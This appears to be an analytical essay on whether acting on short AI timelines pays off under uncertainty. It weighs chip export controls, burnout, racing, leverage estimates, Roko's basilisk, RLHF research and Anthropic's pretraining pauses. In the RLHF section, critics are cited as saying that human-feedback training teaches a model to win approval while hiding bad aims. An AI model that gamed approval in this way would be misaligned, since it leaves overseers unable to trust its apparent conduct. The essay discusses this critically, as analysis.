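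Other suppliers have also filled gaps. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, used monthly trade data to show that American chip exports fell significantly under the controls, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that scarcity has also taught Chinese engineers to write software that uses limited computing power more efficiently.

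Market share is a poor measure of capability, though. Nvidia's share would fall if Washington or Beijing blocked its sales, even if Huawei made no additional chips. Production figures look very different. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing capacity of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, roughly 1–2% of the US total of about 6.9 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029.

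The two sets of figures are compatible. China has far less computing power than it would like, and its companies are now much more committed to domestic suppliers. We would expect to see this after four years of a policy that helps if timelines are short and harms if they are long. We can't tell from the figures how large the later harm will be. China has subsidized its chip industry since 2014, with an estimated $150 billion of public money so far, so some of the industry's growth would have happened without the controls. A larger Chinese industry also may not catch up, since American companies will improve too.

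How strict the controls are may matter more than whether they exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lax ones allow persistent evasion. American policy has recently become stricter. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by late November and had also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Restricted chips had still turned up in at least two Chinese data centers.

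In February, Brookings recommended looser export controls because it believed AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress since then has refuted that premise. The argument that looser controls would be better if progress were slow still stands, because the case for strict controls depends heavily on how soon superintelligence arrives. Export controls remain the best documented example of a policy that could be helpful or harmful depending on timelines.

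### Exhaustion

People who expect AI within a few years may work very long hours, put off having children or stop saving for retirement. If AI does come soon, they will have done the extra work when it was needed, but if AI comes late, they may have worn themselves out.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in 2025, makes this case by comparing two houses. If a house is burning, it makes sense to frighten everyone into moving. If it is sinking into quicksand over decades, the occupants can't stay frightened that long, and they end up just as trapped and also exhausted. The post argues that people worried about AI have relied on fear for about twenty years, and proposes that they stop and reconsider if January 2028 still feels much like 2025.

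Several replies objected to the date. One commenter said that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be only weak evidence against their views. Another accepted that burnout was real but thought the proposal had the order backward. He wanted most people to relax more now and work harder as the end approached, with a few always working at full intensity in case it came early.

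Sprinting because AI may arrive soon can backfire if it leads to burnout. Suppose a researcher can do 1 unit of work a year indefinitely, or sprint at 1.3 units a year for four years and then leave the field. If AI arrives in three years, sprinting produces 3.9 units instead of 3. If it arrives in fifteen, sprinting produces 5.2 units instead of 15. Sprinting gains 0.9 units in the first case and loses 9.8 in the second, so it is the better choice only if the researcher thinks the early arrival is at least about eleven times as likely as the late one, or that each unit of early work is far more valuable.

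It is unclear how likely burnout is. One participant in the discussion claimed that people who work much more than 40 hours a week get more done for about 12 weeks and less after that. Another replied that this contradicted his experience of working such hours for far longer, and that he would want serious evidence for it. A third suggested that the research literature supports only a weak presumption in favor of the claim, which personal experience can easily overturn. One commenter had worked as hard as he could since about 2015 and said he would do the same if his timelines were 15 years longer. Someone else attributed burnout to unrewarded effort rather than long hours. If that is right, long timelines would be particularly hard on people who had expected short ones, since they would see many years of effort with no obvious result.

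Most of this is closer to opportunity cost than to backfire. The researcher who leaves after four years gave up later work to do more early on, but the 5.2 units still exist, and the world is better off than if that person had never entered the field. The post's more serious charge concerns harm to other people. It claims that fear has encouraged contempt for outsiders, deceit about what projects are for, and a belief that the end justifies the means. Such conduct could make the whole field less trustworthy and leave the late world worse than if nobody had acted. The author's own observations are some evidence for this, but they don't show how common the behavior is or whether short timelines cause it.

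### Racing

Belief in short timelines can also lead people to build AI faster. If someone will create superintelligence within a few years whatever anyone does, it may seem vital that a responsible company or country gets there first. Brookings describes an argument of this form for chip controls, in which the country that wins gains a permanent advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the further step of giving up safeguards to win the race.

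If timelines are long, nobody is about to create superintelligence, but a race to build it can bring the date forward. The other harms only make a late arrival worse. The simple expected value calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an act doesn't change which hypothesis is true. Suppose a late arrival is worth 10 units more than an early one because it leaves more time for safety research. If a race raises the chance of an early arrival from 20% to 30%, that shift lowers expected value by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, and the winner's gains have to make up for the loss.

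The usual evidence is historical. *Consider chilling out in 2028* claims that many efforts to reduce AI risk over two decades either had no effect on timelines or shortened them. Its example is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that grew out of the AI safety movement and, according to the post, arguably helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. A commenter adds that critics blamed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays predicting rapid progress, for encouraging an arms race. These insiders' judgments about what influenced whom make it believable that efforts to reduce AI risk can speed up AI, but Google and others were already investing heavily in AI when OpenAI began, and nobody knows how much later today's systems would have appeared without it.

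Clark's list of "no regret" actions also includes investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, which he considers useful on any timeline. Both make it easier to train larger AI systems, so someone who wants more time before transformative AI could well regret them. Whether an action is free of regret depends on a person's goals as well as on when AI arrives.

Short timelines don't imply that anyone should race. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets, partly because China could otherwise steal the results. Lifland and colleagues also think their forecast makes it urgent to pause or slow development. The danger of racing is therefore mainly a reason against publicizing short timelines, since people who hear the warning may decide to speed up. It is a much weaker reason against quieter preparation, such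 as research on controlling AI systems, which gives competitors little reason to hurry.

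## Whether the benefits and harms of acting on short timelines cancel

Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI timelines are short, and that an act gains 4 units of value if they are short and loses 1 unit if they are long. Its expected value is (0.25 × 4) − (0.75 × 1) = 0.25, so it is worth doing. If the loss is 2 units instead, the expected value is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the act does more harm than good on average. The expected benefit and harm cancel when the loss is about 1.33 units.

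In general, if short timelines have probability p and the act gains G when they are short, the break-even loss is

G × p / (1 − p),

which is the gain multiplied by the odds of short timelines. The case for the act survives a counter-wager if the loss is smaller than this. The table gives the figures for a gain of 4.

| Probability of short timelines | Break-even loss | Net value if the loss is 1 | Net value if the loss is 2 |
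|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 35% | 2.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 7.43 | 2.25 | 1.90 |

The gain and the loss have different causes, so it would be a coincidence if they cancelled exactly. Greaves's argument for cancelling applies only to exact counterparts, and a scenario in which early preparation prevents a disaster in 2027 is not the counterpart of one in which it exhausts the public's patience by 2035.

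A near tie is also less troublesome here than in Pascal's mugging. If the loss is 1.30 units, the act is worth 0.025 units, so wrongly rejecting it gives up only 2.5% of the expected gain. In Bostrom's version of the mugging, a 2.5% mismatch was already worth more than Pascal's wallet, and the mugger could increase that value by raising his offer.

### How well the work transfers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote a long reply to Ord's essay on timelines. He agrees that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He says that giving more weight to other experts would move his midpoint later but also raise his probability of a very early date.

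In Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he recently raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. An act that gains 4 if full automation arrives by then and loses 1 if it doesn't has a net value of −0.25 at the old estimate and 0.30 at the new one. He changed his estimate mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected, and he warns that his numbers are still unstable.

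Greenblatt thinks short timelines offer more leverage for several reasons besides neglect. Plans are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's, and people tend to think more clearly about events that feel close. He also expects most kinds of work to achieve more in riskier worlds.

He replies to a counter-wager that work aimed at short timelines transfers well to long ones and generally does little damage there, while work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. If he is right, much of the short-timeline work does net good even if timelines are long, so the critic has no loss from that work to set against the gain. The table shows how much this could matter.

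| Work | AI comes soon (25%) | AI comes late (75%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at short timelines, no transfer | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Aimed at short timelines, good transfer | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Aimed at long timelines, poor transfer | 0.5 | 3 | 2.375 |

If none of the value of short-timeline work transfers to the late case, that work is worth less than half as much as long-timeline work. It is worth more overall if, in the late case, it keeps more than about 61% of the value that long-timeline work has there. If early and late arrival are equally likely, short-timeline work is worth more even without any transfer, at 2.0 compared with 1.75.

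Greenblatt expects transfer but gives no examples. The Forethought note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, describes one way it could happen. Research for short timelines builds up a community of researchers, who can move to other problems if AI arrives later than expected. Their results may lose value faster than their skills. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, so a technique that depends on the details of today's systems could be useless by 2035.

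How much of today's safety work remains useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives late probably depends on the reason for the delay. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin concluded in July that the year's evidence had shortened his AGI timelines by about a year, but he gave four reasons why the wait could still be long. One is that AI could take over AI research and then be limited by a shortage of computing power. The systems of 2035 might then resemble today's, and today's safety methods would have a fair chance of working on them. Another is that current training methods may fail to produce some essential ability, such as learning efficiently in unfamiliar areas. If AGI requires a new method, safety research on current models will be less useful.

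The other two reasons are less informative about transfer. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or how far training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, improves its performance on messier ones. Wiblin was speaking in July, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts from that November make a long wait look less likely than it did then.

Delaney also argues, in *What timelines to act on*, that people who prepare for an early arrival can make new plans if it doesn't happen, whereas people who prepare for a late one may have no time to switch. He makes an exception for projects whose steps must be done in sequence over many years, such as building a community.

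A late start can leave a community much smaller. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism movement, which many people in AI safety belong to, has grown by 10–25% a year. At 10% annual growth, a community that starts three years late will always be about 25% smaller than if it had started on time. At 25%, it will be about 49% smaller. Ord gives the example of AI governance, which was an unfamiliar idea when he met Allan Dafoe, one of the field's founders, ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

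### Whether riskier worlds offer more leverage

Greenblatt acknowledges that his claim about riskier worlds depends on his own view of the risk. Delaney explains how different views can lead to opposite advice. If catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually short timelines, so prevention is most needed there. If catastrophe is very likely, the best hope may be that timelines are long, so it makes sense to prepare for the cases where success is possible.

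A simple model makes both arguments precise. Suppose that a piece of safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1. This raises a 50% chance of avoiding it to 52.4%, but a 90% chance only to 90.8% and a 5% chance only to 5.5%. The same work therefore adds most to the chance of avoiding catastrophe when that chance is near 50% to begin with.

An optimist might think humanity has a 50% chance of a good outcome if AI comes soon and a 90% chance if it comes late. This person should expect the same work to do about three times as much good in the early case. A pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 50% should expect it to do about five times as much good in the late case. The two could therefore agree on how likely each timeline is and still disagree about which one to work on.

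Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. For Greenblatt, that date is about three years away. For Ord, whose forecast is later, it is between five and twelve years away, which would still leave him time to write another book.

### What the future is worth if AI comes soon

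Taylor and MacAskill think the usual comparison leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives. Their Forethought note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches human-level AI first, progress then accelerates sharply, and governments have had little time to adapt. By 2035, society has had a decade to get used to AI, but China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may have longer to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

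The note distinguishes two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that value, for example from preventing a coup that relies on AI, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version, combines them in a formula. Let P₀ and P₁ be the chances of avoiding takeover before and after our work, and K₀ and K₁ the values of the future without takeover before and after it. The total gain is

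(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

K runs from 0 (the value of a future after takeover) to 1 (the value of the best achievable future). If our work raises P from 60% to 65% and K from 0.20 to 0.22, the gain is (0.05 × 0.20) + (0.65 × 0.02) = 0.023. Slightly more than half of this gain, 0.013, comes from trajectory impact.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that the problems in the rows above it have not occurred.

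| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
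| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor puts the chance of this at 50% if China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If the United States does, she puts it at 22% for an arrival of advanced AI in 2027 and 10% for one in 2035. She thinks China's chance of gaining such an advantage rises from 10% in 2027 to 30% in 2035, while the United States' chance falls from 85% to 55%. Her total risk is (0.10 × 0.50) + (0.85 × 0.22) = 24% in 2027 and (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.55 × 0.10) = 21% in 2035. By her estimates, a later arrival makes an American coup less likely but increases the risk from Chinese dominance.

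Both authors rate 2035 highest. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.) On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. MacAskill's ratio is 1.54. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce it that year by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

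Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two probabilities, which concern values and reflection. Holding those constant across the dates lowers the thresholds from 29% and 54% to about 4% and 6%. These are also the shakiest estimates. Taylor calls hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final row. Both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. Before the exercise, they had expected the future to be better in the longer-timeline worlds and had not fully appreciated how much China's growing influence might matter.

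The numbers are therefore weak evidence about which date offers the most leverage. Taylor and MacAskill themselves consider the conceptual point more important. A defender of the wager on short timelines has to consider both how much the work would reduce the risk and what kind of future it would save.

The thresholds also don't account for how likely each scenario is. If 2027 and 2035 were the only possible dates, and work for one had no effect in the other, the reduction required in 2027 for each point of reduction in 2035 would be as follows:

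| Probability of 2027 | Points needed, Taylor's values | Points needed, MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

At 25%, a researcher would need about four times as much influence over the risk in 2027 as in 2035, but at 60% roughly equal influence is enough. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is close to the milestone in the Forethought note, so their forecast would make short-timeline work a good choice for many researchers even on MacAskill's figures.

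### Researchers, funders and other specialists

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the thresholds of 29% and 54%. If AI comes in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new projects will have little time to train staff or usefully spend tens of billions of dollars. Funders can do more with more time. In a slower transition, they might also pay for human-level AI systems to do safety research, since these systems need no recruitment or training. The Forethought note therefore suggests that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

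The note tentatively recommends even later scenarios, such as 2045, for people whose work aims at trajectory impact. Such work has value only if humanity avoids takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid it if AI comes late. However, today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later system built by other methods might lack this advantage.

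It is also unclear whether the future will be easier or harder to improve later. People will understand the problems better by then, but the AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies and would lose influence if governments or Chinese developers took over. Greenblatt says he finds the argument for trajectory work the most sympathetic objection to his view. He currently doubts that this work should take up a large share of total effort or that it has more leverage on long timelines, but he is very uncertain.

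Delaney similarly argues that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. The students will have little influence in 2027 but could have a lot by 2040.

None of these comparisons shows that short-timeline work does harm. A funder who spends heavily on the 2027 scenario may have less to spend in 2035, but this is an opportunity cost.

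### Hedging and betting

Ord wants governments and academics to hedge against an early arrival because the world would be least prepared for it. In his essay for Forethought, he distinguishes this from betting on an early arrival, which means putting so much effort into short timelines that people neglect the other possibilities. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and that some may have started to bet, but he isn't sure because it's hard to know what everyone is working on.

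If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, and work for one case doesn't help in the other, the best division of effort is in proportion to probability times leverage. If short timelines have a probability of 25% and four times the leverage of long ones, the weights are 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 for short timelines and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for long ones, so 57% of the effort should go to short timelines. That is more than twice their probability, but it still leaves 43% for long ones. Even with ten times the leverage, short timelines would get only 77% of the effort.

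If a community with fourfold leverage already devotes 80% of its effort to short timelines, that is too much. The value of the next unit of effort is proportional to 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 for short timelines and 0.75/0.2 = 3.75 for long ones, so a newcomer would do three times as much good by working on the long case. If the community devoted only 40% to short timelines, the newcomer would do more good by working on the short case. Ord's suspicion and Greenblatt's advice could therefore both be reasonable, given different beliefs about how other people divide their effort. Delaney suggests that someone should analyze how the safety community divides its effort, which would help settle the matter.

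Ord also has suggestions for the long-timeline part of the portfolio. By 2035, unemployment could be above 10%, the public could feel very strongly about AI, different companies could be in the lead, and China could have invaded Taiwan, which would cut off the West's largest source of chips. He concludes that people planning for such a world should be more open to policies that would fail today, and less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. They can also spend less time following daily AI news.

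He does not think any of this justifies relaxing. AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and in some cases he gives this more weight than the risk that a project will finish too late.

### Planning only for long timelines

Acting as if AI will come late can also go badly wrong. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but this doesn't entitle the mayor to ignore the danger. Ord fears that many government ministers will similarly choose whichever credible AI timeline suits them. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because by then there may be time for only the crudest responses.

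Delay also faces a counter-wager. In the opening example, with a loss of 1, a government that was about to act and decides to postpone saves 1 unit if AI is late and gives up 4 if it comes soon. If the chance of AI coming soon is 25%, postponing has an expected value of 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25. The loss from postponing may also be harder to repair, because a government that prepared too early can often change course, but nobody could undo an AI takeover.

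Many long-timeline projects would be wasted if AI arrived soon. The Forethought note mentions outreach to high school students and support for junior politicians who might later gain more influential offices. Some long-timeline policies could also do harm. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the method. A company that delayed expensive security until the 2030s could therefore lose its most dangerous secrets in 2027.

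Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Ord splits a forecast that Kokotajlo made before the November update by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

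### Different verdicts for different acts

A commenter on Delaney's post suggested a table with specific actions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Nobody has produced reliable numbers for it, but the evidence is good enough to separate acts that a counter-wager could defeat from those it probably couldn't.

| Act | If AI comes soon | If AI comes late | Can the harm cancel the gain? |
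|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on current AI systems | Methods ready in time | Trained researchers, but possibly outdated methods | Unlikely |
| Abandoning a slow project for urgent work | More help when it is needed | Loss of what the project would have achieved | No harm, but a possibly large opportunity cost |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Protection from theft | Slower progress for as long as it lasts | Yes, if it lasts too long |
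| Warnings that name a single year | More time to prepare | Less trust in later warnings | Possibly |
| Chip export controls | A lead over China | A stronger Chinese chip industry | Yes |
| Racing to build AI first | A possibly more responsible winner | Less time, if the race brings AI forward | Yes |

The case for acting on short timelines is strongest for safety research. If timelines turn out to be long, the worst likely result is wasted effort, so the research has positive expected value at any realistic probability that advanced AI arrives early. A researcher still has to compare it with work aimed at later dates. Which is better depends on the researcher's skills, how well the work transfers to longer timelines, and how many other people are doing the same thing.

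Deciding whether to abandon a slow project also requires this kind of comparison. Taylor and MacAskill warn that some work for long timelines has to start now, and a person with an unusually good long-term project may reasonably continue it while most colleagues prepare for 2027.

The people in charge of security rules and similar policies can change the long-timeline entry. In the opening example, an expiry date that halved the loss of 2 units would raise the net value from −0.5 to 0.25.

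Greenblatt says he would be much less likely to take actions whose possible harm is large relative to their benefit, partly because his estimates could be wrong. This caution applies most to racing, which could make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and to export controls. Giving the controls an expiry date wouldn't fully remove their harm, since Chinese companies already have a reason to stop relying on American suppliers. If the eventual harm is as large as the early gain, the controls are worth having only if short timelines are more likely than not. The AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for an arrival before 2028 doesn't settle whether they are, because it extends to both sides of 50%.

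## AI safety measures that may raise the risk they aim to reduce

Export controls and early warnings do most of their harm if AI comes late. Other safety measures could backfire on any timeline, by speeding up dangerous AI or by helping careless developers take the lead. Critics say this about alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, and about attempts to slow AI development. Unlike a well-known argument about a vengeful AI, these criticisms include steps from the measure to the harm that people can investigate and sometimes block by changing the measure.

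### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, Roko, a user of the LessWrong forum, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not done all they could to help create it. The AI would not exist when these people made their choice, but expecting punishment might still push them to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made it famous. The idea is known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it, because the argument supposedly endangers only people who have heard it.

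According to the wager, a person should help an AI that would punish refusal, even if that AI is very improbable, because helping takes some money or effort while refusing risks a vast punishment. The mirror hypothesis is an AI that punishes the people who did help. Nobody has observed either kind of AI, and no track record or testimony favors one over the other, whereas Pascal's mugger at least makes a promise.

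A defender's best reply is that an AI that punishes bystanders encourages people to create it, while one that punishes its helpers discourages them, so perhaps we should expect more of the first kind. If this worked, it would break the symmetry between the two. But once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it exist any sooner, so the defender has to show that it would carry out a threat it no longer gains from. Roko relied here on a contested decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted others to predict. People would also have to predict that policy well enough to act on it, and hardly anyone has changed their plans because of the basilisk.

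Other AIs have the same incentive. Helping one project makes its competitors less likely to succeed, so a competitor's AI would have an equally good motive to punish that help. An AI that shared human values might also threaten helpers, to deter people from rushing to build dangerous AI. These opposing threats are analogous to the jealous gods in the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. A defender would need to specify which acts count as helping and provide evidence that the AIs that punish inaction outweigh those that punish help.

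As with the mugger, nobody can prove that the two threats cancel exactly. But the wager works only if there is some reason to think that helping makes punishment less likely. There is none, so the decision rests on the ordinary reasons for and against building AI. No experiment could show which punisher is more probable. A donor also couldn't make the donation safer by giving anonymously or choosing a different laboratory, because a critic can always imagine an AI that punishes that too.

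### Training from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. People compared pairs of short clips about 900 times, choosing the better one each time. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot then practiced by trial and error until it earned high scores from that model, a process called reinforcement learning. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

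Alignment research is a wager in that it matters most if AI systems would otherwise pursue the wrong aims. Its mirror hypothesis is that the research makes AI more useful, so companies earn more, invest more and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The 2022 result already confirms that the research makes AI more useful, but how much sooner companies would reach dangerous capabilities is still disputed.

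Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it had sped up AI progress only slightly, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He saw a benefit as well, since researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot evaluate.

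Critics of training AI with human feedback point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way and released in November 2022. ChatGPT drew enormous investment into AI and pushed competitors to release their own chatbots sooner. The critics doubt that a clumsier product, trained without human feedback, would have done the same. They also argue that human feedback teaches a model to win approval, which can hide bad aims without removing them.

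Suppose the research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each month of lost preparation raises it by 0.2 points. The research then reduces the risk overall if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than five months. Christiano's point about adoption matters here because, if companies would have found the method on their own three months later, the research can't have brought dangerous AI forward by much more than three months, however valuable the method was.

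Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 make the later stages of training look more important than Christiano suggested. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the company's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. This only partly supports the critics, because much of the progress came from "reasoning" models, which learn largely from problems with checkable answers and much less from people's preferences. Reinforcement learning clearly mattered, but the data don't show how much earlier it arrived because of the work on human feedback.

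*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Christiano's current support for a pause, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might regret having contributed to it or be glad that at least one alignment method was ready.

The net effect of the original work is therefore a fairly clear case of complex cluelessness. The objection is easier to address when planning new research. A researcher can choose projects that help people oversee AI more than they make AI capable, such as tests for deception, or can share risky results with fewer people. Work on safety will never be completely separate from work on capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), for example, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models both to write code and solve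 science problems and to be honest and harmless.

### Slowing down alone

Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 backflip paper, now runs Anthropic, and his strategy for the company has a similar double effect. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also accelerates it.

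He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The November sequel announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

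Delaying the next models for extra safety work reduces risk most if they would be dangerous without it. But the delay could also raise risk by letting less careful developers gain ground. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put illustrative numbers on the counter-wager. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds the decisive AI quickly and 60% if anyone else builds it. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. That would fall to 60% if the company stopped for good, so on these numbers stopping alone would increase the risk.

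A delay keeps Anthropic in the race, which makes the comparison closer. If the extra work raises Anthropic's own figure from 80% to 81%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the company's chance of being first by less than about 2.4 percentage points. Suppose also that Anthropic is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 days behind its nearest rival to 90 days ahead. Falling back by the full 42 days would lower its chance of being first by 42/180, or 23 percentage points, and the delay would do far more harm than good. Falling back by 3 days would lower that chance by only 1.7 points, and the delay would be worthwhile.

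The best available estimate is close to the lower figure. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn before then. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training instead, in which case the company gave up very little.

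The model estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and Anthropic's own setback could be longer than three days. But if it is also about three days, the counter-wager is much weaker. So is any argument for the delay that depends on buying time, since nobody can prepare for much in three days. The benefit would then have to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security also makes the mirror hypothesis less likely, because stealing Anthropic's weights is one of the fastest ways for a less careful developer to catch up.

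Amodei's other proposal would slow AI development more. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones until 60 to 90 days after they finish training it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

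| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The wait applies to each new model, so its effects add up, unlike those of a single postponed training run. Gould and Bostock explain that the total effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They doubt that the wait would provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

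Some critics consider these measures far too timid. The statistician Olle Häggström previously compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He may be right about the danger, but a company that delayed much longer on its own would also give its rivals much more time, which would strengthen the counter-wager.

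A slowdown that also binds rivals avoids this problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once. Even a law that imposed the waiting period only on American companies would prevent Anthropic's American rivals from overtaking it by skipping the wait.

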